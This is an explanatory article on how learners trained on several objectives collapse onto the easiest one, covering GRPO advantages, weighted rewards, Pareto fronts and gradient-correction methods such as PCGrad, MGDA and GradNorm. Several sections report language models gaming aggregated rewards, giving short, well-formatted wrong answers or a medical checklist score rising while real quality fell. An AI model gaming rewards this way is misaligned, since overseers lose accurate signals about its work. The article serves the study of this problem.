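# Collapse onto the easiest objective when a learner is judged on several criteria

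## Background: one learner, several objectives

Developers often train a single machine-learning system on several objectives at once, where an objective is something the system is scored on. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, for example, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve mathematics problems using three rewards. A response earned 1 point for correctness if its final answer matched the reference answer, and 1 point for format if it placed its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. The length reward favoured short responses, falling along a curve from 1 to 0 as the response grew to 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A response of 1,000 tokens still earned 0.94, and one of 2,000 tokens earned 0.75.

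If a trainer adds these scores together, a tidy wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets 1.94 points out of a possible 3. Solving the problem adds one more point, but it is by far the hardest of the three things to learn. Training may then end in collapse onto the easiest objective, in which the learner puts its effort into an easier objective and persistently neglects a harder one that it could have improved on. Schools, hospitals and firms have a similar worry when they judge staff on several measures.

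### Losses, gradients and shared parameters

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Large language models have billions of them. A loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some training data. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed.

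Training consists mostly of one repeated operation, the gradient step. The computer works out the gradient and moves every parameter a small distance against its slope:

new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇L for the gradient of the loss L, and η for the step size. The operation is local, meaning that it uses only the gradient at the current parameters.

A network trained on several tasks has a loss for each. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design in which a shared layer converts the input into an internal representation, and a small "head" for each task computes a prediction from it. In the simplest linear version, the prediction for task i is xᵀWaᵢ, where x is the input, W holds the shared parameters and aᵢ is the head for that task. Sharing W lets related tasks pool their training data, but a training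 step that changes W to improve one task also changes the predictions for all the others.

### The weighted sum and the Pareto front

An ordinary gradient step needs one number to reduce, so the trainer has to merge the losses. The usual method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each loss by a fixed weight and adds the results:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

Hu and colleagues say a weighted sum of the objectives has been the default choice in multi-task learning since the field began. Practitioners typically find the weights by trying many settings. The gradient of the sum is the sum of the separate gradients, each multiplied by its weight. An objective's effect on a step therefore depends on the size of its gradient as well as its weight, so equal weights do not guarantee equal effects.

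A toy case with one shared parameter shows how this works. Let the loss for task 1 be (θ − 1)², which is minimized at θ = 1, and the loss for task 2 be (θ + 1)², which is minimized at θ = −1. Suppose training starts at θ = 2, where the losses are 1 and 9. With each loss weighted by one half and a step size of 0.1, a single gradient step moves θ to 1.6 and lowers the losses to 0.36 and 6.76. Both keep falling until θ reaches 1. Between θ = 1 and θ = −1, any move that lowers one loss raises the other.

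The outcomes in that last stretch form the Pareto front. An outcome belongs to the front if no achievable alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. The weights determine where on the front training ends up. Equal weights lead to θ = 0, with a loss of 1 on each task, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to θ = 0.6, with losses of 0.16 and 2.56. The loss on task 2 is high in the second case only because the tasks conflict and the trainer gave task 2 a small weight. A learner stuck at θ = 2, by contrast, could still improve on both tasks.

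Two results from Hu and colleagues affect how to interpret a low score. They proved that in a linear network whose shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its best training loss at the same time, so the front shrinks to a single point. They extend this result to sufficiently wide non-linear networks. Large models may therefore face fewer unavoidable trade-offs on their training data than the toy case suggests. In narrower networks, the tasks compete for capacity, and a weighted sum cannot in general reach every point on the front. In one three-task example, the outcome that balanced the tasks lay in a valley of the front that no choice of weights could reach.

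Both results concern the best outcome available for a given sum. They don't cover the path that gradient steps take, or how far a model has got when the training budget runs out.

### Reinforcement learning from rollouts

The losses above compare an output with a known target. A long mathematical solution has no single target text, since many derivations end in the right answer, but a program can still check the answer. Reinforcement learning uses such checks. The model samples each token of a response from its own probabilities, and the trainer scores the result. A response sampled and scored this way is called a rollout. Training then makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable and those of low-scoring rollouts less probable.

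The strength of that adjustment depends on the rollout's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the rollouts it is compared with. In simplified form, the update for one question is the average, over its rollouts, of the advantage times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Moving the parameters along that gradient makes the response more likely, so a positive advantage raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. The scoring rule does not need to be differentiable, so a tag checker or a token counter can serve as a reward just as well as a learned judge.

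An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate what score to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and uses their average as the expected score. For a rollout with reward rᵢ in a group whose rewards are r, the advantage is

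Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Every token in the rollout receives this same advantage. Published examples differ slightly in how they compute the spread. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of rollouts, which gives advantages of +1 and −1 to any two rollouts with unequal rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, divide by one less than that number and get ±0.71. The worked figures below follow the first convention.

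GRPO takes one reward per rollout. According to Liu and colleagues, the common practice when there are several rewards is to add them up and apply GRPO's formula to the total. This discards some information about which objectives a rollout met. The weights vary from project to project. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists 2.0 points for a correct answer to a grade-school math problem and five smaller bonuses for tags, structure and the presence of an answer. The bonuses add up to 1.7 points, so a well-formed wrong answer can earn 46% of the maximum.

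Adding an easy reward to a hard one does not always harm performance on the hard one. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and format, using 16 rollouts per question. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language. This lowered performance slightly, which the company accepted because it made the reasoning easier to read.

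### Why equal rewards produce no learning

If every rollout in a group earns the same total reward, each reward equals the group mean, so the numerator of the advantage formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Wang and colleagues define the advantage as zero in that case, while *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator. Both methods give every rollout an advantage of zero, so the group contributes nothing to the step.

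Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the step exactly for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If k of the G rollouts in a group are correct, the step equals

√(k(G − k)) / G

multiplied by the difference between the average direction that favours the correct rollouts and the average direction that favours the incorrect ones. For a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.5 when four rollouts are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all or none are. They call a group of the last kind silent. If each rollout has a chance p of being correct, a group is silent with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At p = 0.5 that is under 1% for groups of eight, and at p = 0.05 it is 66%. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they put the overall share of silent groups at 44%.

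Some trainers avoid the waste by discarding such groups. The system in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until it has a full batch of questions that each have both right and wrong answers.

When several rewards are summed, the rollouts in a group can all get the same score on one objective but different scores on the others. The table shows four rollouts on a question too hard for the model. Each objective is worth up to one point, and for simplicity the length reward is either 0 or 1.

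| Rollout | Correct | Format | Short | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The group still provides a training signal, but that signal contains no information about correctness. All rollouts share the same correctness score, which cancels when the mean is subtracted, so removing the correctness reward would leave every advantage unchanged. The whole update goes toward tags and brevity. Likewise, once every rollout in a group has its tags in order, the format reward has no effect in that group. An objective's influence within a group depends on its weight and how much its rewards vary.

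Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages grow larger on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With a graded length reward, two wrong but well-formatted rollouts that score 0.94 and 0.93 for length receive advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if only one had solved the problem. We can't tell from the formula alone how much this matters over a long training run, since other questions in the batch may have mixed results on correctness.

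### Principals and agents

Economists study a comparable situation in organizations. A principal, such as an employer or a school authority, chooses the measures that determine an agent's pay. The agent does the work and decides how to divide effort among several tasks, but the principal cannot observe that effort directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of this situation. In its main version, the burden on the agent depends only on total effort, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. They give the example of factory workers on piece rates, who may raise output at the expense of quality when output is easy to count and quality is not. They also cite critics of paying teachers by test scores, who feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill tested skills.

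Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. The designer becomes the principal, the reward replaces the pay scheme, and the AI system divides a finite budget of effort among the dimensions of quality. Their proof assumes that the system behaves as if it were maximizing a particular weighted objective within that budget, which researchers would have to test for each system. Their main result concerns qualities that the evaluation leaves out, whereas the language model in the opening example may neglect correctness even though it is scored.

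Workers and networks also differ in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that human agents have interests of their own, whereas the designer sets an AI system's goal, though a conflict can still arise if the stated reward departs from what the designer wants. A worker can also read a pay scheme and plan around it, while a gradient step depends only on the slope at the current parameters. The worker is limited by hours, and the network by training steps or room in its shared parameters. The comparison between the two fields is an analogy, and finding where it fails requires evidence from both.

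## What makes an objective easy, and what counts as collapse

When format seems easy and correctness hard, "easy" can mean at least five different things. The objective's score may rise a lot per unit of training, effort or money. The objective may give the learner frequent feedback, or it may have a large gradient. The learner may already show the behavior before training starts. Or the objective may be easy to measure. An objective scored by a tag checker often has all five properties, which makes them hard to tell apart, but other objectives have only some of them.

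### Five senses of "easy"

Gradient size is a poor guide to how easily an objective can be improved. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained language models on several tasks at once, sampling each task equally often. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient for programming problems was up to 15 times as large as the one for a set of mathematics problems, yet the programming reward was among the slowest to rise. In a second mix, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those of harder mathematics, but it improved least in the second half of training. The model finished with 99% accuracy on arithmetic, so a task can be easy to perform but hard to improve because little is left to gain.

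Wu and colleagues then sampled tasks more often when their gradients were larger. This should have raised average accuracy if larger gradients meant a task was easier to improve on. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the mathematics mix instead fell from 69.7% to 66.0%, and accuracy on the hardest set within it fell from 41.4% to 34.2%. A smaller model's average rose by about one point, so gradient size doesn't seem to predict, in either direction, which tasks are easier to improve on.

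How often a learner gets feedback depends on the scoring as well as the task. *Cog-DRIFT* describes the extreme case, in which problems are so hard that the model never samples a correct answer and so never receives a nonzero reward. Finer scoring can help. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained separate specialist models, each on one reward. In pilot runs, specialists rewarded for the quality of their reasoning became more capable than one rewarded only for a correct final answer. But frequent feedback does not guarantee improvement. A specialist trained on clarity alone received a clarity score for every response during training, yet did not become meaningfully clearer.

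Behavior that a model already shows may need no reward of its own. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) rewarded only correct answers, which a program extracted from between tags. With a suitable prompt, the untrained model already produced the right format most of the time, and it quickly became more reliable with training. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models and found that strict format rewards discouraged exploration, particularly in models that were poor at following instructions. Those models could not easily produce the required format, even though it was easy to measure.

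### The allocation rule

Of the five properties, only cheapness directly determines where a score-maximizing learner should put its next unit of effort. Let sᵢ(eᵢ) be the score on objective i after eᵢ units of effort, and let the learner maximize

S = w₁s₁(e₁) + w₂s₂(e₂), with e₁ + e₂ = E

where E is the total effort available. Write gᵢ for the marginal gain, which is the slope of sᵢ at the current level of effort. Moving a small amount δ of effort from objective 2 to objective 1 changes the total by about

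δ(w₁g₁ − w₂g₂)

The move pays whenever w₁g₁ is larger than w₂g₂. Effort therefore goes where weight times marginal gain is highest.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies the same reasoning to checklists for medical answers. A correct judgment about how urgently a patient needs care may earn the same points as a reminder to drink water. The model can add the reminder with almost no effort, but it cannot reliably do the clinical reasoning that the judgment requires. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not as a proof of where training ends up.

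Suppose each unit of effort raises the format score by 0.10 and the accuracy score by 0.02, and each score has a maximum of 1. With equal weights, the first 10 units all go to format. Accuracy comes first only if its weight is more than five times that of format, because 0.02 times the accuracy weight must exceed 0.10 times the format weight. The table compares equal weights with a six-to-one ratio in favor of accuracy.

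| Units of effort | Format, equal weights | Accuracy, equal weights | Format, 6 to 1 | Accuracy, 6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weights change the order of learning and the scores during learning, but they make no difference once there is enough effort for both objectives.

A neural network does not follow this rule exactly, since a gradient step can improve several objectives at once. Suppose format and accuracy each depend on a separate parameter, with the same slopes of 0.10 for format and 0.02 for accuracy. With equal weights, each step moves the format parameter five times as far as the accuracy parameter, and each unit of movement raises the score five times as much, so the format score rises 25 times as fast. Accuracy still rises as fast as it would without format. Format slows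 accuracy's improvement only if the two compete for something they share, such as parameters, rollouts or a limit on step size.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on accuracy, format and length, and averaged its scores over three mathematics benchmarks. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it. When accuracy had twice the weight of each other reward, it fell only to 45.9%, which suggests that a moderate change of weights can reduce the loss without preventing it. This fits the rule if accuracy was more than twice as hard to improve as the other rewards, but they did not measure how hard each was to improve. The rule alone would also predict that the model learns accuracy later, not that it loses accuracy it already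 had.

### When a delay becomes collapse

In the worked example, the learner shifts its effort to accuracy as soon as format saturates. Ease alone therefore explains only the order in which the objectives are learned. In a collapse, the learner also keeps neglecting the harder objective even though it could have improved on it. Explaining this requires at least one further assumption: that effort runs out, that the easy objective never saturates, or that early gains on the easy objective damage performance on the hard one.

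A learner's effort is limited, so it matters how long it takes to start improving on the hard objective. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied models trained on easy and hard problems together. In their theory and their multiplication experiments, progress on easier problems made slightly harder ones learnable when the problems covered a smooth range of difficulty. Large gaps in difficulty produced long periods without progress on the harder problems. Some of these periods ended in a sudden jump, while others lasted until the end of the run. Learning easy problems first can therefore help a model learn the hard ones, but if the gaps are large, training may end before the model learns them.

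Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, reached a similar conclusion for a small reinforcement-learning problem with two tasks and one shared parameter. Progress on one task could stall or reverse progress on the other, but the only stable end point was solving both. In this model, the learner neglects a task only temporarily, during a plateau, unless training stops too soon. The same problem had no plateau under supervised learning, where the learner sees the right answer regardless of what it would have done.

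A nearly perfect reward still affects training in any group where it varies, so saturation is less clear-cut than the worked example suggests. If 99% of rollouts have correct tags, about 8% of groups of eight will still contain at least one failure. If the trainer standardizes each reward separately, the only failure in such a group gets a format advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each failure when half the group fails. Format therefore affects fewer groups as it saturates, but its effect in those groups can be large. A graded length reward is more likely to keep its influence than a tag checker, since two responses rarely have exactly the same length. When Wang and colleagues reduced the weight of nearly saturated rewards, accuracy was higher in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons, which suggests that this remaining influence lowers accuracy, though they trained each configuration only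 once.

The evidence that early gains can do damage is more direct. In the equal-weights run by Yuan and colleagues, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090 as short, well-formatted wrong answers came to dominate the rollouts. This also weakened the signal for accuracy. If every question were equally hard, the fall would raise the share of groups of eight answers that are all right or all wrong from 9% to 47%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so these percentages are only a rough guide, but they show how a temporary lead could become hard to reverse. Yuan and colleagues use the term "reward-profile collapse" for the underlying loss of information about separate rewards.

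*FrameThinker* (2025) gives another example, from a model that can retrieve frames while answering questions about long videos. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped retrieving frames. An immediate guess reliably earned the format points, while an attempted retrieval could contain a format error and earn nothing.

Easy rewards do not always cause collapse. *SSRL* (2025) trained models to search their own knowledge in a set sequence of steps, and adding a format reward improved performance on every benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) added a reward for brevity on grade-school mathematics and nearly halved the length of solutions without a significant loss of accuracy. The outcome may depend on whether the easy behavior helps with the hard one. In *SSRL* the format structured the search itself, while in *FrameThinker*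 the safest way to get the format right was to skip the useful work. No experiment here varied that relationship while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

### Could the learner have done better?

A low score on the hard objective does not establish collapse, because the learner may have been unable to improve. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes runs where the format reward reaches 1 while accuracy stays near zero on problems that the model cannot yet solve. Removing the format reward might not raise accuracy in these runs. This can be tested by training a learner on the hard objective alone, with the same starting model, data and budget. If it improves and the jointly trained learner does not, lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation. If neither improves, as with the clarity specialist in *Lexicographic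 Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, the case for collapse is weak.

*APEX* (2026) made this kind of comparison for an image generator with four rewards. Under fixed weights, the accuracy of text in the images reached 0.88, but the aesthetic score barely improved. An adaptive method raised a separate score for predicted human preference to 98% of the specialist's level. The untrained model already scored well, so that figure understates the gap. Gains over the untrained model are a better basis for such comparisons. By that measure, the adaptive method achieved about three-quarters of the specialist's improvement, and fixed weights about half.

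A specialist can do worse than a learner trained on several rewards, so its score is not always an upper limit. Verma trained a search agent on answer correctness alone, and that run collapsed, while a run with several rewards did not. The better reference is the highest score any training method achieved on the hard objective from the same start and within the same budget. Whether the objective "could have improved" still depends on the methods available. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote problems that the model could not solve into easier forms and adjusted their difficulty as the model learned. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods.

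### Collapse or a chosen trade-off

A trainer may knowingly give up some accuracy for brevity, so an outcome on the Pareto front is not a failure just because one score is low. To rule out a trade-off, we need to show that an achievable alternative improves the hard objective without making the easy ones worse, or at least scores higher on the trainer's own weighted sum.

The main remedy proposed by Yuan and colleagues does not pass this test for the 4-billion-parameter model. It raised accuracy to 60.7%, but format and length fell so far that the equal-weight average was 66.8, compared with 75.4 under fixed weights. Someone who really valued the three objectives equally would prefer the fixed weights. A rival method in the same experiment settles the matter. It gave more weight to whichever rewards had recently improved most, and its average scores were higher on all three objectives:

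| Training method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight to recent improvers | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| Main remedy | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The fixed-weight outcome was therefore not on the Pareto front for these averages, and good format and brevity did not require such low accuracy. This makes it a clearer case of collapse than the fall in accuracy alone would suggest.

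### Collapse or a faulty measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. For example, a model might learn to produce answers that a faulty checker accepts. Collapse can happen even when every measure is sound. Yuan and colleagues point out that in their case the accuracy reward correctly recorded the fall in accuracy, but gains elsewhere kept that fall from showing in the total.

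Scoring each objective separately helps to distinguish collapse from faulty measures. If the total rises while the score for the hard objective stalls or falls, that suggests collapse. If all the rewarded scores rise while a held-out criterion (a measure of quality that the trainer records but never rewards) gets worse, the rewarded measures themselves are suspect.

A faulty measure and compensation between items can occur together. In the medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while a held-out score based on physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0, which suggests a faulty measure. Keeping the checklist items and changing only how they were combined recovered about a third of the loss, so compensation between items was also part of the problem.

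### Loss of diversity and deliberate curricula

Researchers also use "collapse" when a model's outputs become too similar to one another. This can happen with a single objective. In the correctness-only run that Verma describes, the model's choices became less varied and learning stalled, although there was no easier reward to pursue instead. Conversely, a model could write varied responses that are all tidy, short and wrong. To tell these problems apart, researchers need to measure diversity as well as the score on each objective, and ideally do a run without the easy reward. If diversity falls just as much in that run, competition between objectives is not needed to explain the drop.

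A deliberate curriculum also starts with easy work, but the trainer plans to move on to harder work. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, divided problems into four levels of difficulty and gradually shifted sampling toward the hardest. Easy problems helped early in training, but if they stayed too common, the model overfitted to them and gave short answers that skipped the reasoning. The schedule shifted the model's focus, as saturation does in the worked example.

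The benefits of such schedules are uncertain. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared several orderings with random sampling on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, using the same number of updates for each, and found no consistent advantage for any ordering. On arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps, for example, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 28% after an easy-to-hard curriculum and 27% after random sampling, up from 3% before training. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that easy-to-hard training favored hard problems and the reverse order favored easy ones, but neither matched uniform mixing overall.

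The right comparison for a curriculum is therefore uniform mixing with the same budget, with both scored separately at each level of difficulty. Low scores on hard problems are expected halfway through an easy-first schedule. They are evidence of collapse only if they stay below the scores from uniform mixing after the schedule has reached the hard problems.

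## Gradient conflict and gradient dominance in multi-task learning

A learner that masters the easiest task first may still learn the others later, so an explanation of collapse must show how progress on one task can hold back another. Since about 2017, researchers in multi-task learning have looked for this mechanism in the gradients of the shared parameters. According to Hu and colleagues, much of the work on specialized training methods was motivated by the belief that, when gradients conflict, these methods work better than minimizing a weighted sum of the task losses, though comparisons with well-tuned weights have since called that belief into question. The direction and relative size of the gradients both matter, and correcting one doesn't necessarily correct the other.

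### When a shared step harms one task

Call the negative of a task's gradient its improvement direction, because a small step that way lowers the task's loss fastest. The inner product of two directions multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, which happens exactly when their inner product is negative. Dominance concerns length: one gradient dominates when it is so much longer than the others that it determines the shared update. To compare the lengths of two gradients g₁ and g₂, they use

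Φ = 2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²)

which equals 1 when the lengths match and approaches 0 as they move apart.

For example, a network with two shared parameters might have an improvement direction of e = (4, 0) for the easy task and h = (−1, 1) for the hard task. Their inner product is −4 and their cosine is −0.71, so the gradients conflict. The easy task's gradient has length 4, almost three times the hard task's 1.41.

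Training on an equally weighted sum of the two losses moves the parameters along e + h = (3, 1). A step of size η along any direction d lowers a task's loss by about η times the inner product of d with that task's improvement direction. A step along (3, 1) therefore lowers the easy task's loss by about 12η and raises the hard task's loss by about 2η.

The general condition follows from the same calculation. With φ as the angle between e and h, the hard task's loss changes by about

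−η(|h|² + |e||h| cos φ)

The first term is the hard task's own pull and the second is the effect of the easy task. The total is positive, meaning harm, exactly when

|h| < −|e| cos φ

In the example, the right-hand side is 2.83 and |h| is only 1.41. If the two gradients had equal lengths, the condition could never hold, because −cos φ is at most 1. Even exactly opposed gradients would then cancel and leave both tasks unchanged. Conflict can therefore cause first-order harm only when the lengths differ, and only to the task with the shorter gradient. With more tasks, *GeoMerge-OPD*, a 2026 paper on robot control, finds first-order harm to a task only when the weighted opposing terms outweigh the task's own improvement.

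Changing the weights can stop a step from harming either task, even though the gradients still conflict. If the hard task has w times the weight of the easy one, the step e + wh helps the hard task when w is above 2 and the easy task when w is below 4, so any value between 2 and 4 helps both. The inner product of e and wh is still negative because, as *CORD* (2026) points out, a positive weight changes its size but not its sign. *Preventing Conflicting Gradients in Neural Marked Temporal Point Processes* (2024) reports the same effect in networks trained to predict the time and type of the next event. Scaling down the dominant timing loss barely changed how often the gradients conflicted, but training began to favour the event type, and predictions of it improved.

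The condition applies only to small steps. A task the network has already learned has a gradient near zero, so the inner product predicts almost no change in its loss. But a finite step away from a minimum still increases the loss. *WeAct* (2026) gives this as the reason later training can damage a capability that a language model has acquired, even when the gradients do not conflict.

### Three corrections to the same step

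PCGrad, the method that Yu and colleagues introduced, removes from each direction the part that opposes the other. For the easy task, the calculation is

e − (e·h / |h|²)h = (4, 0) + 2(−1, 1) = (2, 2)

The result is at right angles to h, so moving along it does the hard task no first-order harm. For the hard task, it is

h − (h·e / |e|²)e = (−1, 1) + ¼(4, 0) = (0, 1)

PCGrad adds the two corrected directions and moves along (2, 3). The easy task now improves by 8η and the hard task by η. PCGrad does not change gradients that do not conflict, so in that case it does not prevent a longer gradient from dominating a shorter one.

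A trainer could instead equalize the gradients' lengths and keep their directions. Scaled to length 1, the two gradients become (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their sum is (0.29, 0.71). The easy task improves by 1.17η and the hard task by 0.41η. The gradients conflict as much as before, but neither is long enough to make the combined step worsen the other task.

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted a third method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), to deep networks. It considers every weighted average ae + (1 − a)h with a between 0 and 1, and takes the shortest. For two tasks the answer has a closed form:

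a = (h − e)·h / |h − e|²

with a cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. Here a = 6/26, or about 0.23, and the step is about (0.15, 0.77). Both tasks improve by 0.62η. The gains are equal because the shortest average lies at right angles to the line joining e and h, which gives it the same inner product with both.

The table shows the first-order gain per unit of distance moved because the raw steps have different lengths. In this example, each correction amounts to choosing weights for that one step, although *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts PCGrad and MGDA in separate families. All three choices fall between 2 and 4, the range that helps both tasks.

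| Rule | Step | Weight of hard relative to easy | Gain on easy | Gain on hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | 1 | 3.79 | −0.63 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 2.4 | 2.22 | 0.28 |
| Equal lengths | (0.29, 0.71) | 2.83 | 1.53 | 0.54 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 3.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The protection slows the easy task considerably. MGDA favours the hard task here only because the hard task has the shorter gradient. Suppose the easy task is nearly finished, with direction (0.1, 0), and the hard one has direction (0, 1). MGDA then puts 99% of the weight on the easy task and moves along (0.099, 0.0099), so the hard task makes about 1% of the progress it would make alone. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly rescale MGDA's step because it shrinks as gradients come to oppose each other, but rescaling does not stop MGDA from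 favouring the task with the smaller gradient. If the hard task's gradient is exactly zero, as when a model gets no correct answers and so no signal about correctness, the shortest average is zero and the easy task stops improving too.

The average is zero at what Sener and Koltun call a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves every task to first order. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) proved in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* that, with smooth losses and a suitable step size, training approaches such a point if each step is a weighted average of the gradients that conflicts with none of them. The theorem does not determine which stationary point training approaches, and this matters in the one-parameter case from the background, with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)². From θ = 2, PCGrad takes the same steps as the plain sum until θ reaches 0.82.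 There the gradients oppose each other exactly, each projection is zero, and PCGrad stops with losses of 0.03 and 3.31. The plain sum continues to θ = 0, where both losses are 1. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this stopping point in their convergence theorem, but argue that gradients estimated from random samples of data will rarely be exactly opposed.

With more than two tasks, PCGrad also loses its guarantee not to harm any task. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) works through a case with three tasks that improve in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1). Any nonzero step harms at least one of them. PCGrad processes the tasks in random order and moves by (0.6, 0) on average, which makes the third task worse.

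### GradNorm and the rate of progress

Equal gradient lengths do not guarantee equal progress. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, therefore tied the desired length of each task's gradient to how far behind the task was. GradNorm first computes each loss as a fraction of its starting value. It divides that fraction by the average over all tasks to get rᵢ, which is above 1 for tasks that are progressing more slowly than average. The target length for task i's weighted gradient is

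(average gradient length) × rᵢ^α

where the trainer picks α to set how strongly laggards should catch up. At each training step GradNorm nudges the weights to bring the actual lengths closer to their targets, then rescales the weights so that their sum stays fixed. To save computation, it usually measures the gradients only in the last layer that the tasks share.

Setting α to 0 gives equal gradient lengths, as in the table. Suppose the easy task's loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the hard task's only to 80%. Then r is 0.4 for the easy task and 1.6 for the hard task, so the hard task's target length is 4^α times the easy task's. In the running example, meeting these targets with any α above 0.25 raises the hard task's relative weight above 4, and the shared step then harms the easy task. A trainer might accept that harm for a while, but it shows that balancing rates of progress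 is a different goal from avoiding harm.

Chen and colleagues illustrated dominance with two artificial regression tasks that differed only in the scale of their outputs, 1 for one task and 100 for the other. Under equal weights, the large-scale task suppressed learning on the small-scale one. They describe large-scale tasks as harder because the targets vary more, so dominance favoured the hard task here. A large gradient may reflect only the units of the loss. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that gradient size was a poor guide to what a language model could improve.

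The GradNorm paper also reports results for a network that predicts depth, object categories and surface orientation from photographs of rooms. A network trained only on surface orientation had an error of 0.169 on that task, compared with 0.192 for a network trained on all three tasks with equal weights. GradNorm with α = 1.5 reduced the three-task network's error to 0.174 and also lowered its errors on the other two tasks. Equal weighting therefore led to mild neglect of surface orientation, since its error could be reduced without making the other tasks worse.

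### The three-part hypothesis

Yu and colleagues hypothesized that conflict seriously harms multi-task training when it coincides with very unequal gradient lengths and high curvature, a combination they called the "tragic triad". They pointed out that averaging conflicting gradients is still the right way to lower the total loss. In the example, the plain sum lowers the total by 10η to first order, while PCGrad's longer step lowers it by only 9η.

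Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes along a step. When it is high, a first-order estimate overstates how much the dominant task improves and understates how much the other task worsens. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 10 in every direction for both losses, the first-order estimates for the plain sum are a fall of 1.2 in the easy loss and a rise of 0.2 in the hard loss. Curvature adds 0.5 to each, so the easy loss falls by 0.7 and the hard loss rises by 0.7. The total loss stays the same, although the first-order estimate was a fall of 1.0.

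PCGrad does not help in this version of the example. Its step is slightly longer, and the total loss rises by 0.4. Yu and colleagues proved that one PCGrad step gives a total loss no higher than a plain step under three conditions. The cosine must be at most −Φ, the step size must be large enough, and the curvature along the plain step must be at least ξ times the maximum curvature, where

ξ = (1 − cos² φ)|g₁ − g₂|² / |g₁ + g₂|²

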